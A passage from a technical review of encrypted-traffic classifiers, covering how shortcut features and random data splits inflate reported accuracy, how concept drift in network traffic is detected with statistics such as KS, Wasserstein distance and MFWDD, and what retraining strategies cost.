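The protection a user needs depends partly on how long the traffic stays sensitive. An observer can record padded traffic, save training visits from the same month, and classify the recording years later with a better model. Random padding that defeats today's classifiers may not protect the traffic from that later model, but constant-rate sending still would.

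## Why do models that score highly in testing depend on features that do not last?

A classifier can fail on traffic from machines it was not trained on, even when no protocol has changed and nobody has disguised the traffic. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Shortcut in Generalization* with ISCXVPN, a widely used 2016 dataset of app traffic with and without a VPN. When they split its flows randomly between the training and test sets, the classifier YaTC had a macro-F1 of 78.3 percent. When they instead put all the flows opened by any one machine in the same set, so that every test flow came from a machine absent from the training set, macro-F1 was 23.2 percent, although the traffic was no newer.

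In the random test, YaTC had probably learned to recognize both the apps and the machines. Recognizing the machines is a shortcut, and shortcuts account for many of the highest published scores.

### How a random split gives away the answer

Many classifiers label single packets instead of whole flows. To test one, researchers often pool the packets from every flow, train on a random 90 percent and test on the rest. A 20-packet flow typically has about 18 packets in the training set and two in the test set. The model can label those two by recognizing their flow, which is much easier than recognizing the website.

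TCP sequence numbers alone can be enough for a model to score highly in testing. Each side of a connection starts from a random number between 0 and about 4.3 billion and adds one for every byte it sends. If a server starts at 3,000,000,000 and sends 100,000 bytes from site A, its packets' sequence numbers all fall within about one 43,000th of the range. A model that trains on most of these packets can learn to associate numbers just above three billion with site A. It will label the remaining packets correctly in testing, but the rule is useless for the next visit to A, which starts from a new random number.

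Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe several other fields with the same weakness.

| Field | What determines it | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Client address and port | The recording machine, which usually picks a new port for each connection | The machine or the flow |
| Sequence and acknowledgment numbers | A random start, then the bytes sent | The flow |
| IP identification number | A random start, then the packets sent | The flow |
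| IP header checksum | The other header fields, including the identification number | The flow |
| TCP timestamps | The sender's clock | The flow and the time of recording |
| TCP window size | Free buffer space and congestion | Network conditions during the recording |

Some of the byte-reading classifiers in their survey hid addresses and ports, but none hid the other fields in the table.

Yu's team measured the leak by changing how many packets each flow contributed. With one packet per flow, splitting by packet and splitting by flow gave nearly the same accuracy, as expected. With all packets included, splitting by packet gave accuracy 17.8 points higher on ISCXVPN and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC, the old malware dataset.

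Keeping each flow on one side of the split stops this leak, but flows from the same recording session can still have a lot in common. In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, one model scored 99.2 percent macro-F1 on a public dataset after a random split, but 56.7 percent when all flows from one capture file stayed on the same side. The researchers also trained a classifier on only the capture file's identifier. After the random split, the identifier was almost enough to predict the label, and the classifier scored 98.3 percent. It scored exactly zero when the test files were new.

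The same researchers found no such gap in the month of QUIC traffic from the Czech network, where splitting the data at random, by date, by client or by session made no statistically detectable difference. On a network with half a million users, many clients use each popular service, so recognizing a client does little to identify the service. The problem is much worse in small laboratory datasets, where one machine may have produced most of an app's traffic.

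### Shortcuts and signals that expire

Some features stop working even though they were never shortcuts. Google's certificate, for instance, had the same length for every user, so its length was a real clue to the website until Google changed it. A sequence number is a shortcut because it has no connection to the website. One way to tell the two kinds of feature apart is to ask whether the feature would have worked for a different user on the same day.

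The server's address can be a lasting feature or a temporary one. On the Czech network, it identified more than half of the services almost perfectly for weeks. In a laboratory dataset, it may only show which of a company's many servers responded when the data was collected.

In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared how stable different packet fields are across networks. They used recordings of the same apps on two networks, one with a steady 100-megabit connection and one with a 10-megabit connection, heavy packet loss and about 200 milliseconds of delay. For each field, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its distributions on the two networks, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size but only 0.06 for TCP data length and 0.05 for IP packet length. Packet lengths therefore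 depend much less on the network than window size does, although an app update or a new protocol can still change them.

Retraining works when a feature such as certificate length has changed, because the model learns the new value. It doesn't fix reliance on shortcuts if researchers collect and split the new data in the same way, because the new model learns another shortcut, scores highly in testing and fails again in use.

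Shortcuts can also distort the split between loss of information and loss from mismatch. Suppose a model's accuracy without a leak would be 60 percent in both spring and autumn, but a leak raises both matched scores to 95 percent. If the spring model scores 55 percent on autumn traffic, the identity gives a mismatch loss of 95 − 55 = 40 points, although changes in the traffic lowered accuracy by only 5. Some published losses from drift may contain this kind of error, perhaps including YaTC's after the change of key exchange.

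### What is left without the identifiers?

Wickramasinghe's team ran 348 experiments with ET-BERT and YaTC on ten websites from each of two TLS 1.3 datasets, CipherSpectrum and CSTNET. In each experiment, they hid certain fields and retrained the model on the altered traffic. They also cut the traffic into samples in 12 ways and averaged the results.

With no fields randomized or hidden, ET-BERT's average accuracy was 96 percent and YaTC's was 90. Randomizing addresses and ports lowered these to 51 and 62 percent. Where one connection could supply several samples, also randomizing the sequence numbers, identification numbers and checksums lowered accuracy by another 5 or 6 points. Randomizing timestamps and window sizes instead lowered it by 4 to 6. Hiding the SNI made little difference, lowering accuracy by 1 point for ET-BERT and 6 for YaTC, partly because many samples ended before the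 name appeared.

The averages include some strange results. When ET-BERT received the first five packets in one direction of a CipherSpectrum connection, replacing addresses and ports with random values lowered its accuracy from 90 to 8 percent, slightly worse than guessing among ten sites. One of Huang's byte-reading models did far better on four times as many sites, also without addresses, so the 8 percent more likely reflects a failure of training than a lack of remaining information. The random values may have contributed, since Wang's team found that they generally do more damage than zeros because they add noise.

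Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested whether the models could learn anything from the encrypted bytes themselves. With only those bytes as input, ET-BERT reached 12 percent accuracy and YaTC 30 percent. When the researchers replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, which left only the length, YaTC's accuracy rose to 39 percent. Replacing the bytes with random ones brought it back to 30 percent, so the ciphertext was acting as noise that made the length harder to use.

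Claims that models find patterns in encrypted content may come from old data. The team counted 98.9 percent of the sessions in ISCXVPN and 94.7 percent of those in USTC-TFC as unencrypted.

### Frozen and retrained encoders

In a pre-trained classifier, an encoder trained on unlabeled traffic turns a packet or flow into a list of numbers, and a small classifier turns that list into a label. Researchers can freeze the encoder and train only the small classifier to see how much the encoder learned in pre-training. They can also retrain both, but the labeled data may then overwrite most of what the encoder had learned.

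Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*. They tested models with reported accuracies of up to 98 percent by having them identify 120 websites from single packets, and kept all packets from a flow in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy barely reached 40 percent with retrained encoders and stayed below 30 percent with frozen ones. The exception was the team's own Pcap-Encoder, trained to answer questions about header fields. A simple model did as well or better with much less computation.

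Zhao and colleagues say that most earlier work splits by packet. Of the eight earlier models in their table, four split by packet, three split by flow, and YaTC's method is unknown. They also point out that ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba, another pre-trained model, were pre-trained on some of the datasets used for their final test.

The 40 percent figure understates what these models can do with a whole flow, because a packet from the middle of a connection carries little information. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) split CSTNET by flow and hid addresses and ports. ET-BERT's accuracy was 25.4 percent on single packets and 62.6 percent on the first five packets of each flow.

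### Finding shortcuts without a model

Wang's team looked for shortcuts in 19 public datasets without training a classifier. Their tool, BiasSeeker, scores each header field X by how much it reveals about the label Y:

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty in the field or the label alone. If each of ten apps ran on its own phone, the phone's address would score 1. A field unrelated to the label would score about 0.

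Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three kinds of task the team examined (VPN traffic, malware and encrypted apps). But shortcuts and useful signals can both score high, so someone who knows the protocols still has to judge each field. In *ShortcutCatcher*, a follow-up to the work on frozen encoders, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues try to automate that judgment by comparing a model's behavior on its training data and on a separate dataset.

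Wang's team then measured the effect of hiding suspicious fields on six datasets. Zeroing addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy by only 1.4 to 10.3 points, much less than the drops Wickramasinghe's team found. Zeroing the SNI raised accuracy slightly on three datasets, although Wang and colleagues describe the loss from removing addresses or names as consistent. Their random split could still put flows from one recording session in both the training and test sets, so NetMamba may have relied on other traces of the session instead.

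Yu's results show that one field can easily replace another. On ISCXVPN, a model that received only the destination port lost 48.0 points when the team split the data by flow instead of by packet, so the port must have been a powerful shortcut. Yet removing the port from a model that had all the fields lowered its score by 0.1 points, because other fields contained the same information.

### Does a drop at test time prove dependence?

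Researchers often test whether a trained model relies on addresses by replacing them with zeros in the test data and measuring how far the score falls. But the model was not trained on zeroed addresses, so its score may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if it could classify the flow without an address. Yu and colleagues separated these effects by also training models on traffic with zeroed addresses. The table gives macro-F1 in percent and splits each drop using the same identity as before.

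| Model and dataset | Addresses intact | Zeroed only in testing | Zeroed in training and testing | Loss of information | Loss from mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 | −0.1 | 11.1 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 47.1 | 31.0 |

For YaTC and NetMamba, the whole drop of 11 to 13 points came from treating the test data differently, so it doesn't measure how much information the addresses added. ET-BERT regained 31 points but remained 47 points below its original score. Yu's team suggests that the addresses held information that nothing else in the packet could replace, that zeroed addresses didn't suit an encoder pre-trained on a different format, or both.

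Liu's results suggest that addresses contributed to the high scores. On CSTNET flows, leaving addresses and ports visible raised ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 60.0 to 85.2 percent and YaTC's from 74.4 to 92.9 percent. Since both models gained so much, a quirk of ET-BERT's pre-training alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

A model that fully regains its score without addresses may still rely on shortcuts. YaTC scored 99.5 percent on USTC-TFC without addresses, but only 75.2 percent on the same dataset in Yu's separate test with unseen machines. It had probably learned other features that identified the machines.

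Testing on unseen machines can lower a model's score for reasons other than the loss of shortcuts. If most of an app's flows came from one or two machines, moving one of them to the test set also leaves fewer examples for training. The machines may also have run different software. So the 55 points that YaTC lost on ISCXVPN are probably more than its shortcuts alone had added. Yu's team provided clearer evidence by varying the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. As that share rose from zero to 100 percent, ET-BERT gained 32 points with all fields visible but only about 8 with identifiers hidden.

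### Clean inputs can still fail on another network

Even a model without these identifiers can perform poorly on another network. Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *One Task to Rule Them All*, using TLS traffic from the Czech network and from the telecom company Orange. Both recordings date from October 2021, so age could not explain a difference between them. The team selected the same 25 services in each and applied the same labeling rules. The models received only the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets that carried data.

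They trained on Czech traffic and tested on both networks, including an Orange recording from June. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Czech network | Orange, June | Orange, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 90.9 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| Nearest neighbor | 87.0 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| Boosted trees | 93.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| Smallest transformer | 70.5 | 18.1 | 14.7 |

With a different way of scaling the inputs, the largest transformer reached 35 percent on the October traffic, the best result of any model. Training on Orange and testing on the Czech network gave similar scores.

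These inputs can't reveal an address or a sequence number, but they still reflect the users' devices, the delay to each server and the version of an app that people in one country use. These are real differences between networks, not errors in how the data was split. The mix of services also changed, because the team trained on equal numbers of flows per service while some services were much more common in the Orange data. Whichever cause mattered more, testing on later days from the same network had not revealed the problem. Accuracy was still around 90 percent when the model was trained on flows from the first three days of a two-week Czech recording and tested on flows from the last three.

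Akbari and colleagues also found that researchers design models to suit the data they have. DF was 98 percent accurate on its original Tor dataset, with 95 sites, but only 71 percent accurate on Orange traffic, with eight categories. A transformer designed for the Orange data scored 86 percent there and 81 percent on the Tor data. DF needs roughly 200 packets to do well, but three quarters of Orange's flows had fewer than 50.

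### Does pre-training help under shift?

In principle, a model pretrained on a large, varied collection of traffic should depend less on the peculiarities of one labeled dataset. The strongest evidence for this comes from Liu and colleagues, who argue that ET-BERT and YaTC used poorly chosen pretraining tasks. ET-BERT splits traffic into overlapping pairs of bytes, so the neighbors of a hidden pair already contain both bytes the model has to predict. Liu's model, AlignTraffic, combines two encoders that predict single bytes and learns to match their representations of the same flow.

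With flows kept whole and identifiers hidden, AlignTraffic beat the best of three tree-based models by 6 to 31 points of macro-F1 on four tasks. The team also trained it on one region of China and tested it on others without retraining. It scored 96.1 percent in Beijing and 88.7 percent in Xi'an, while an industrial baseline scored 95.4 and 84.0. Its lead was larger in Xi'an, where both models did worse, which is consistent with pre-training helping on unfamiliar traffic.

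Much of AlignTraffic's accuracy comes from a signal that may not last. On CSTNET, shuffling the bytes of the first packet lowered accuracy from 90.4 to 61.1 percent, while shuffling the other four packets lowered it only to 89.0 percent. The first packet usually contains the unencrypted ServerHello, which changes with the server's software and the key exchange. If the team shuffled the bytes only at test time, some of the drop would come from the mismatch between training and test data.

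AlignTraffic also performed much worse when given less input. On single CSTNET packets, it scored 25.0 percent macro-F1, while the tree-based models scored 63.7 percent. On Tor traffic, no model scored above 26 percent.

None of these comparisons shows what the same network would have scored without pre-training. Choi tested this on the Czech QUIC traffic with two versions of a transformer, one pre-trained to match flows to domain names and the other trained directly on the labels. In the week after Google's certificate changed, the two versions had almost the same accuracy, 69.7 and 69.5 percent. The version without pre-training did better on macro-F1, at 45.9 percent against 40.2. But both versions learned from the same week of flows, so this test can't rule out a benefit from pre-training on a larger and more varied collection.

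Choi moved the pre-trained encoder to another dataset, with five Google apps. The encoder raised the F1 score, weighted by class size, from 71.2 to 81.9 percent on traffic that people had generated, but lowered it from 94.9 to 91.9 percent on scripted traffic. Pre-training on a real network may therefore help most when the new traffic also comes from real users.

### How close do simple baselines come?

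The nearest-neighbor method in Akbari's table scored within 5 points of the best transformer on Orange traffic and higher than boosted trees. The same simple method almost caught up with Choi's pre-trained model after Google's certificate changed.

Choi offers one reason why such a simple method can do so well on laboratory datasets. When a script repeats the same actions under the same conditions, a random split by flow may put nearly identical flows in both the training and test sets, so the method can succeed by copying the label of the closest training flow. This explanation doesn't apply to Choi's own test, where the method had to label later traffic from a live network.

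It was much weaker on rare domains there, with a macro-F1 17 points below the pre-trained model's before the certificate change and 14 points below afterward. Choi's boosted trees did far worse than either, but they stopped improving after one round of training, probably because many classes had very few examples. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of how well boosted trees can perform.

The computing times differ even more than the scores. Choi's pre-trained model took about 34 hours to train, while the nearest-neighbor method built its index in 0.3 seconds. But the nearest-neighbor method has to search the stored flows for every new flow. At the measured speeds, it would need more than nine hours to label the third week's 33.8 million flows, compared with 17 minutes for the pre-trained model.

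## How can drift be detected and measured?

An operator with labeled traffic can easily measure drift by comparing a model's predictions with the correct labels each week. But labels for live traffic are scarce, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is making them scarcer. Researchers therefore also look for signs of drift in unlabeled traffic and in the model's confidence. These signs are easy to collect but often misleading.

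### Testing in time order

*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of a study of Android malware detectors, gives three rules for a realistic test. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within a test window, examples of all classes must come from the same dates. The mix of classes must match the mix in real use.

Traffic researchers can easily break the rule about dates. Rimmer's team, for example, crawled its sites in four groups, one after another. A model trained on all four groups could tell some sites apart partly by when the team recorded them.

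Using windows of whole weeks also helps. In *Concept drift and model degradation in network traffic classification*, Jančička (2024) trained a model on Czech traffic from January 1, 2022, which was a Saturday and a public holiday. Its F1 score was 0.92 the next day but about 0.7 on the working days that followed.

Scores for each class can reveal failures that don't show up in an average. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to recognize 21 types of smart-home device from flow statistics, then tested it every week for two years. Recall held up for six device types, declined for eleven, and fell and recovered for four. For one home hub, recall was high until late February 2023, low until early August and then high again, so testing only the first and last weeks would have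 missed a failure of more than five months.

The most useful control is a model retrained on the newer traffic. When Azizi's team added each week's labeled flows to the training data and retrained, the decline almost disappeared, so nearly all of it had come from a mismatch between the training data and the newer traffic. Retraining took about 3.4 million labels, far more than most operators could obtain.

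To summarize a series of test scores in one number, *TESSERACT* (2018), the original study, introduced the area under time, or AUT. Let f(k) be the score in window k, with N windows of equal length:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

A model with a perfect score in every window has an AUT of 1. Here are three invented series of monthly macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | AUT |
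|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at first, then fails | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mediocre but steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trained afresh each month | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the failing model, averaging each pair of neighboring months gives 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.55. The mean of these values, 0.70, is the model's AUT. The steady model has the same AUT, but an operator who replaces models every two months should prefer the failing model because it starts stronger. The failing model's AUT is 0.20 below that of the freshly trained models, and this gap is its average loss from mismatch.

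The malware results show how much time order can matter. Two detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 when the training and test data mixed apps from all five years. When they were trained on 2014 apps and tested on the next four years, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. These AUTs are nearly equal even though one detector led by 0.55 to 0.51 in the second year and the other by 0.39 to 0.35 in the third, so the extended *TESSERACT* also computes AUT over shorter periods.

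### Comparing traffic without labels

Without labels, an operator can still compare the features of recent flows with those of the training flows. Two common statistics do this one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of flows whose value for the feature is at most x, with F_S for the training traffic and F_T for the new traffic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them:

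KS = max |F_S(x) − F_T(x)|

W = ∫ |F_S(x) − F_T(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the old values would have to move to match the new ones. Dividing it by the feature's standard deviation makes distances comparable between features measured in bytes and those measured in milliseconds.

Suppose 30 percent of flows have a certificate packet of exactly 700 bytes, and the certificate grows by 40 bytes. The cumulative distribution curves then differ by 0.30 between 700 and 740 bytes, so the KS statistic is 0.30. The Wasserstein distance is 0.30 × 40 = 12 bytes, or 0.03 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 400 bytes. The default threshold in the software that Jančička used is 0.1, so the Wasserstein distance would not trigger an alarm. But a model that recognized a service by the 700-byte packet size could now misclassify 30 percent of flows.

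The KS test is more likely than the Wasserstein distance to raise unnecessary alarms because, with enough flows, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent significance level, two samples of 1,000 flows must differ by about 0.06 to count as drift, but two samples of 100,000 must differ by only about 0.006. Jančička and colleagues therefore use the KS test for individual services, which have fewer than 1,000 flows a day in their data, and the Wasserstein distance for the traffic as a whole.

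### Weighting features by their importance

Neither statistic considers whether the model uses the feature. A large shift in a feature that the model ignores does no harm, while a small shift in its main feature can ruin it. MFWDD, the detector that Jančička's team developed, accounts for this by multiplying each feature's drift s by its importance w to the classifier:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights sum to one

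The next table applies the formula to a model with three features in two cases. In the first, a slower link delays late packets. In the second, the certificate grows by 160 bytes in 30 percent of flows. The drift values are Wasserstein distances, measured in standard deviations.

| Feature | Weight | Slower link | Longer certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of packet 4 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Size of packet 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
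| Gap before packet 20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Plain average | | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Weighted sum S | | 0.03 | 0.096 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.05, the plain average raises an alarm for the harmless delay and misses the certificate change. The weighted sum avoids both errors, but it would still miss the 40-byte change, for which S is 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024.

The 2024 paper on MFWDD includes an extra factor of 1/n in the formula, where n is the number of features. Soukup and colleagues dropped it in their 2025 benchmark. The weights already sum to one, so the factor only makes S smaller. With three features, S for the longer certificate would be 0.032, and the threshold would have to fall from 0.05 to about 0.017 to raise the same alarms. With 90 features (the size, direction and timing of 30 packets), the threshold would have to fall to about 0.0006.

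Both papers also give 0.5 as an example threshold, but the benchmark can't have used it to produce its results. In one of its tests, S averaged 0.053 over the year and the detector raised 191 alarms. If S had been at least 0.5 on 191 days, the average would have been at least 0.26. In Jančička's thesis, the alarm threshold is half the threshold for a single feature. With the default single-feature threshold of 0.1, that gives 0.05, which is probably the value the benchmark used.

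### A year of alarms on the Czech network

Soukup and colleagues tested the detector on the year-long Czech TLS recording. They trained boosted trees on the first week, then compared each day's flows with the reference data. In one version, they never updated the model. In the other, after each alarm they replaced the oldest reference flows with that day's flows and retrained the model. They ran both versions with and without feature weights.

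| Model | Feature weights | Alarms | Average drift | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | Yes | 191 | 0.053 | 0.546 |
| Never retrained | No | 335 | 0.086 | 0.546 |
| Retrained after alarms | Yes | 33 | 0.029 | 0.857 |
| Retrained after alarms | No | 28 | 0.026 | 0.856 |

Retraining after alarms raised the average F1 score by 31 points, but much of that gain might have been possible without a detector. The alarms led to 33 retrainings a year, about one every 11 days, and the study doesn't compare this with retraining equally often on fixed dates.

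The weights improved the retrained model's score by only 0.002. For the model that was never retrained, they cut the number of alarms by 43 percent, but that isn't clearly an improvement. That model's F1 score averaged 0.546, so it probably needed replacing on many of the days when the weighted detector raised no alarm.

The first large cluster of alarms came with the March change to the network's monitoring software. These alarms were correct in that the model had become less accurate, but the users' traffic had not changed. A detector that uses only the recorded features can't distinguish changes in traffic from changes in monitoring, so an operator also needs a log of changes to the monitoring equipment.

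Later alarms came mostly from the recurring drift in packets 1 and 4. Drift also rose every weekend, sometimes almost to the threshold, with little effect on accuracy.

Another cluster of alarms came at the end of the year. Soukup and colleagues call this incremental drift, in which traffic moves from one pattern to another in stages. But a sudden change can also cause several alarms in a row, because each update replaces only some of the old reference flows (about 30 percent in Jančička's experiments). If traffic changes permanently overnight and S is 0.12, 70 percent of the reference flows are still old after one update, so S falls to about 0.084 and sets off a second alarm. After another update, S is about 0.048, just below the threshold. The pre-Christmas absences that Hynek and colleagues describe may also have contributed.

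Soukup's team intends the procedure as a benchmark for comparing datasets, so they also separated the 28 services that had drifted most often from the rest. With retraining, the average F1 score for the more stable group was 91 percent, about 5 points higher than for the full dataset.

That gain probably overstates the benefit of separating the services. The detector raised 53 alarms for the stable group, so that group's model was also retrained more often than the model for the full dataset. The team also chose the groups using alarms from the whole year, which an operator could not have known in advance. Without retraining, removing the 28 services made no significant difference, because the March software change also affected most of the other services.

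### What do these detectors miss?

Between May and July, the retrained model's F1 score fell without S rising to match. Soukup and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's complexity and suggest a lower threshold. But some losses would go undetected at any threshold.

A test that uses only unlabeled features cannot detect concept shift that leaves P(x) unchanged. Suppose two equally popular sites renew their certificates, and each new certificate is the size of the other site's old one. A model that relies on certificate size would misclassify every visit to the two sites, but the overall distribution of sizes would stay the same, so the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance would both be zero. Testing each site separately would reveal the swap, but that requires labels for the new visits.

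An exact swap is unlikely, but a partial one is plausible among services that run on the same company's servers and software. After Google's certificate changed, for example, the Czech classifiers mostly mislabeled one Google service as another.

Tests of single features can also miss a change in how features relate to each other. For example, if large fourth packets used to come with short gaps and now come with long ones, each feature may keep its old distribution while the combination changes. Soukup's team tried maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares several features jointly, but found no benefit for their classification tasks.

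A change can also affect too few features to trigger an alarm. Jančička's first, simpler rule for the month of Czech QUIC traffic raised an alarm only if at least half of the ten most important features had drifted. The model's accuracy declined in the first test week, but the rule never raised an alarm, because usually at most a few features had drifted. One packet-size feature drifted repeatedly, and in Google's traffic it never returned to its old distribution. Jančička considers this further support for the certificate explanation. The rule's failure led to the idea of weighting features by importance.

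### What sets off false alarms?

The reference traffic strongly affects which alarms a detector raises. Jančička compared each day of the TLS recording around the March software change with four reference periods.

| Reference period | Result around the March change |
|---|---|
| The day before | No alarm for the change, but more drift around weekends |
| The same weekday a week earlier | Alarms for seven days in a row |
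| The previous seven days | An alarm on one day |
| The first week of the recording | Alarms every weekend, then drift at or near the threshold every day |

Comparing each day's traffic with the same weekday a week earlier removes the weekly cycle, but it shows a lasting change for only a week, because the new traffic then becomes the reference. The first week is a better reference for judging whether an old model still suits current traffic, as long as the operator allows for weekends.

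Even a real change in the features may not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In the first week of Azizi's test, the model recognized the Philips Hue Bridge, a hub for smart lights, almost perfectly. The hub's feature values covered only part of the range in the training data, so the model had trained on similar values, but a statistic that compares whole distributions would have indicated drift.

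To avoid this, Azizi's team built a detector that checks only for unfamiliar values. For each device type and feature, it estimates how common each value was in training and marks the rarest 1 percent as unusual. It flags a new flow if any of the flow's 22 features has an unusual value for the predicted device type.

Without any updates over the two years, the detector flagged on average 77 percent of misclassified flows but also 51 percent of correctly classified ones. If one flow in ten were misclassified, only about one in seven flagged flows would be an actual error.

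Testing 22 features per flow causes some of the false alarms. If the features were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of looking unusual, about 20 percent of ordinary flows would have at least one unusual value (1 − 0.99²²). In the first six months, the detector flagged 29 percent of correctly classified flows. That share rose as devices began to produce new patterns that the classifier still handled correctly, so the detector had to be updated.

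Its alarms can still help an engineer find out what changed. In late 2022 the classifier began mistaking a Wansview camera for an Apple HomePod, and the unusual features were the largest packet size and the size of the first packet with content. When it later mistook the same camera for an Amazon Echo Dot, the unusual features were byte totals, which suggests a separate change.

### Is the model's confidence a better signal?

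Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the model's scores for all classes into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest serves as the model's confidence in its answer. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) proposes comparing the distribution of these confidence values in live use with a baseline. This needs no labels and reduces the many features of each input to one number. Features that the model ignores can't affect that number, so there is no need to choose how much weight to give each feature.

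Chen and colleagues use confidence to monitor traffic from individual apps. They count low-confidence flows in each time window, and the lower a flow's confidence, the more it adds to the count. When the count for an app passes a limit, they treat that app as drifted. They update the whole model if many apps drift, even slightly.

They warn that a fall in confidence doesn't prove drift, but they also call it a necessary condition for drift to do harm. That claim is too strong, because in the example of the two sites that swap sizes, the model would be as confident as before while misclassifying every visit.

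Evidence from traffic also suggests that models are often overconfident. *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) tested app classifiers on traffic that included advertisements, trackers and other background connections. Softmax scores tended to overstate confidence on uncertain flows. An alternative method that models the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters filtered out these flows more accurately and left more of the traffic classified. The paper also proposes using the share of uncertain flows as a drift alarm, but this remains untested.

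Abbasi trained small traffic classifiers to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. When the larger model relied on a shortcut, the small model learned the larger model's excessive confidence even though it never received the shortcut feature as input. Removing a suspicious field from a small model's input therefore doesn't guarantee that its confidence is trustworthy.

Rejecting low-probability predictions has a similar weakness in malware detection. In *Transcending Transcend* (2020), it helped only slightly in the first year and became increasingly erratic as drift got worse. The paper instead recommends credibility, a measure that is low when a new example fits its predicted class worse than most known examples of that class do.

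For smart-home devices, confidence worked about as well as feature-based detection. Azizi and colleagues used each signal to decide how many randomly chosen flows to label each week before retraining. The average F1 score was 0.893 using unusual feature values and 0.894 using the number of flows with confidence below 80 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The feature-based signal also identifies which features changed.

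After an alarm from either signal, an operator can check the model by labeling a small random sample of all recent traffic, including connections that use ECH. With 400 flows and accuracy near 90 percent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Checking only the flagged flows would make the model look worse than it is and would miss errors the detector overlooked.

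## What keeps a classifier accurate, and what does it cost?

Retraining on fresh labeled traffic is the most reliable remedy for drift, but labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer or none.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A complete new set of labeled flows each time | Nearly all loss from mismatch, until the traffic changes again |
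| Incremental learning | A few new labeled flows per class at regular intervals | Most loss from mismatch |
| Training on synthetic variation | A good guess about how traffic will change | Mismatch of the kind that the designers imitated |
| Adapting to unlabeled traffic | Plenty of current traffic and a usable old model | Part of the loss from mismatch |
| Abstaining | A reliable sign that a flow is unfamiliar | Nothing, but it prevents some wrong labels |

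An operator can also drop inputs that change often, such as the handshake packets on the Czech network, but then loses whatever useful information they still carried.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Retraining on a fixed schedule makes costs predictable, but a sudden change can lower accuracy until the next run. Suppose a change like the one to Google's certificate lowers accuracy by 13 points and happens once a month on a random day. If the operator retrains at the end of each month, the model is out of date half the time on average, which lowers average accuracy by 6.5 points. If a drift alarm goes off within a day and retraining takes three more, the average loss is 13 × 4/30, or about 1.7 points.

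Collecting labels would take most of those three days, because the new training flows have to be captured after the change. The operator should also keep some older flows, since some changes reverse. For example, a model trained only on traffic from the Christmas holidays would probably do badly in January.

### A little fresh data every week

Shusterman and colleagues tested three ways to update a model with fewer resources, using 26 weeks of Chrome visits to 100 websites. Incremental learning fine-tunes the model every week, starting from the previous week's version. Transfer learning fine-tunes the original model once, shortly before use. N-shot learning trains a network to place visits to the same site close together, then labels a new visit by comparing it with a few recent examples.

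At each update, each method used either ten or two fresh visits per site, compared with 100 for full retraining. The table shows the trend in accuracy, in points per week, on the machine that installed browser updates.

| Method | Ten fresh visits per site | Two fresh visits per site |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental learning | +0.06 | −0.27 |
| Transfer learning | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| N-shot learning | 0.00 | −0.09 |

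The accuracy trend was −0.69 without updates and +0.02 with full retraining. According to the study's abstract, incremental learning nearly maintains accuracy with 2 percent of the data, but these results support that claim only with 10 percent of the data. With two visits per site, the model would lose almost 7 points of accuracy over 25 weeks.

N-shot learning did best with two visits, but its network also trained on extra visits collected every two weeks, so the comparison isn't quite fair. On the machine with the fixed browser, N-shot learning's accuracy declined slightly faster than incremental learning's.

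These trends also don't measure how accurate a method was to begin with. A model that dropped to 80 percent in the first week and stayed there would have a trend close to zero. The trend for the model without updates implies a loss of about 17 points over 25 weeks, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points, so much of the drop must have come early.

With ten visits per site, incremental learning needs 25,000 fresh visits over 25 weeks, while transfer learning needs 1,000, collected once. Transfer learning therefore suits an attacker who can collect data only shortly before the attack.

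### What would a year of updates cost?

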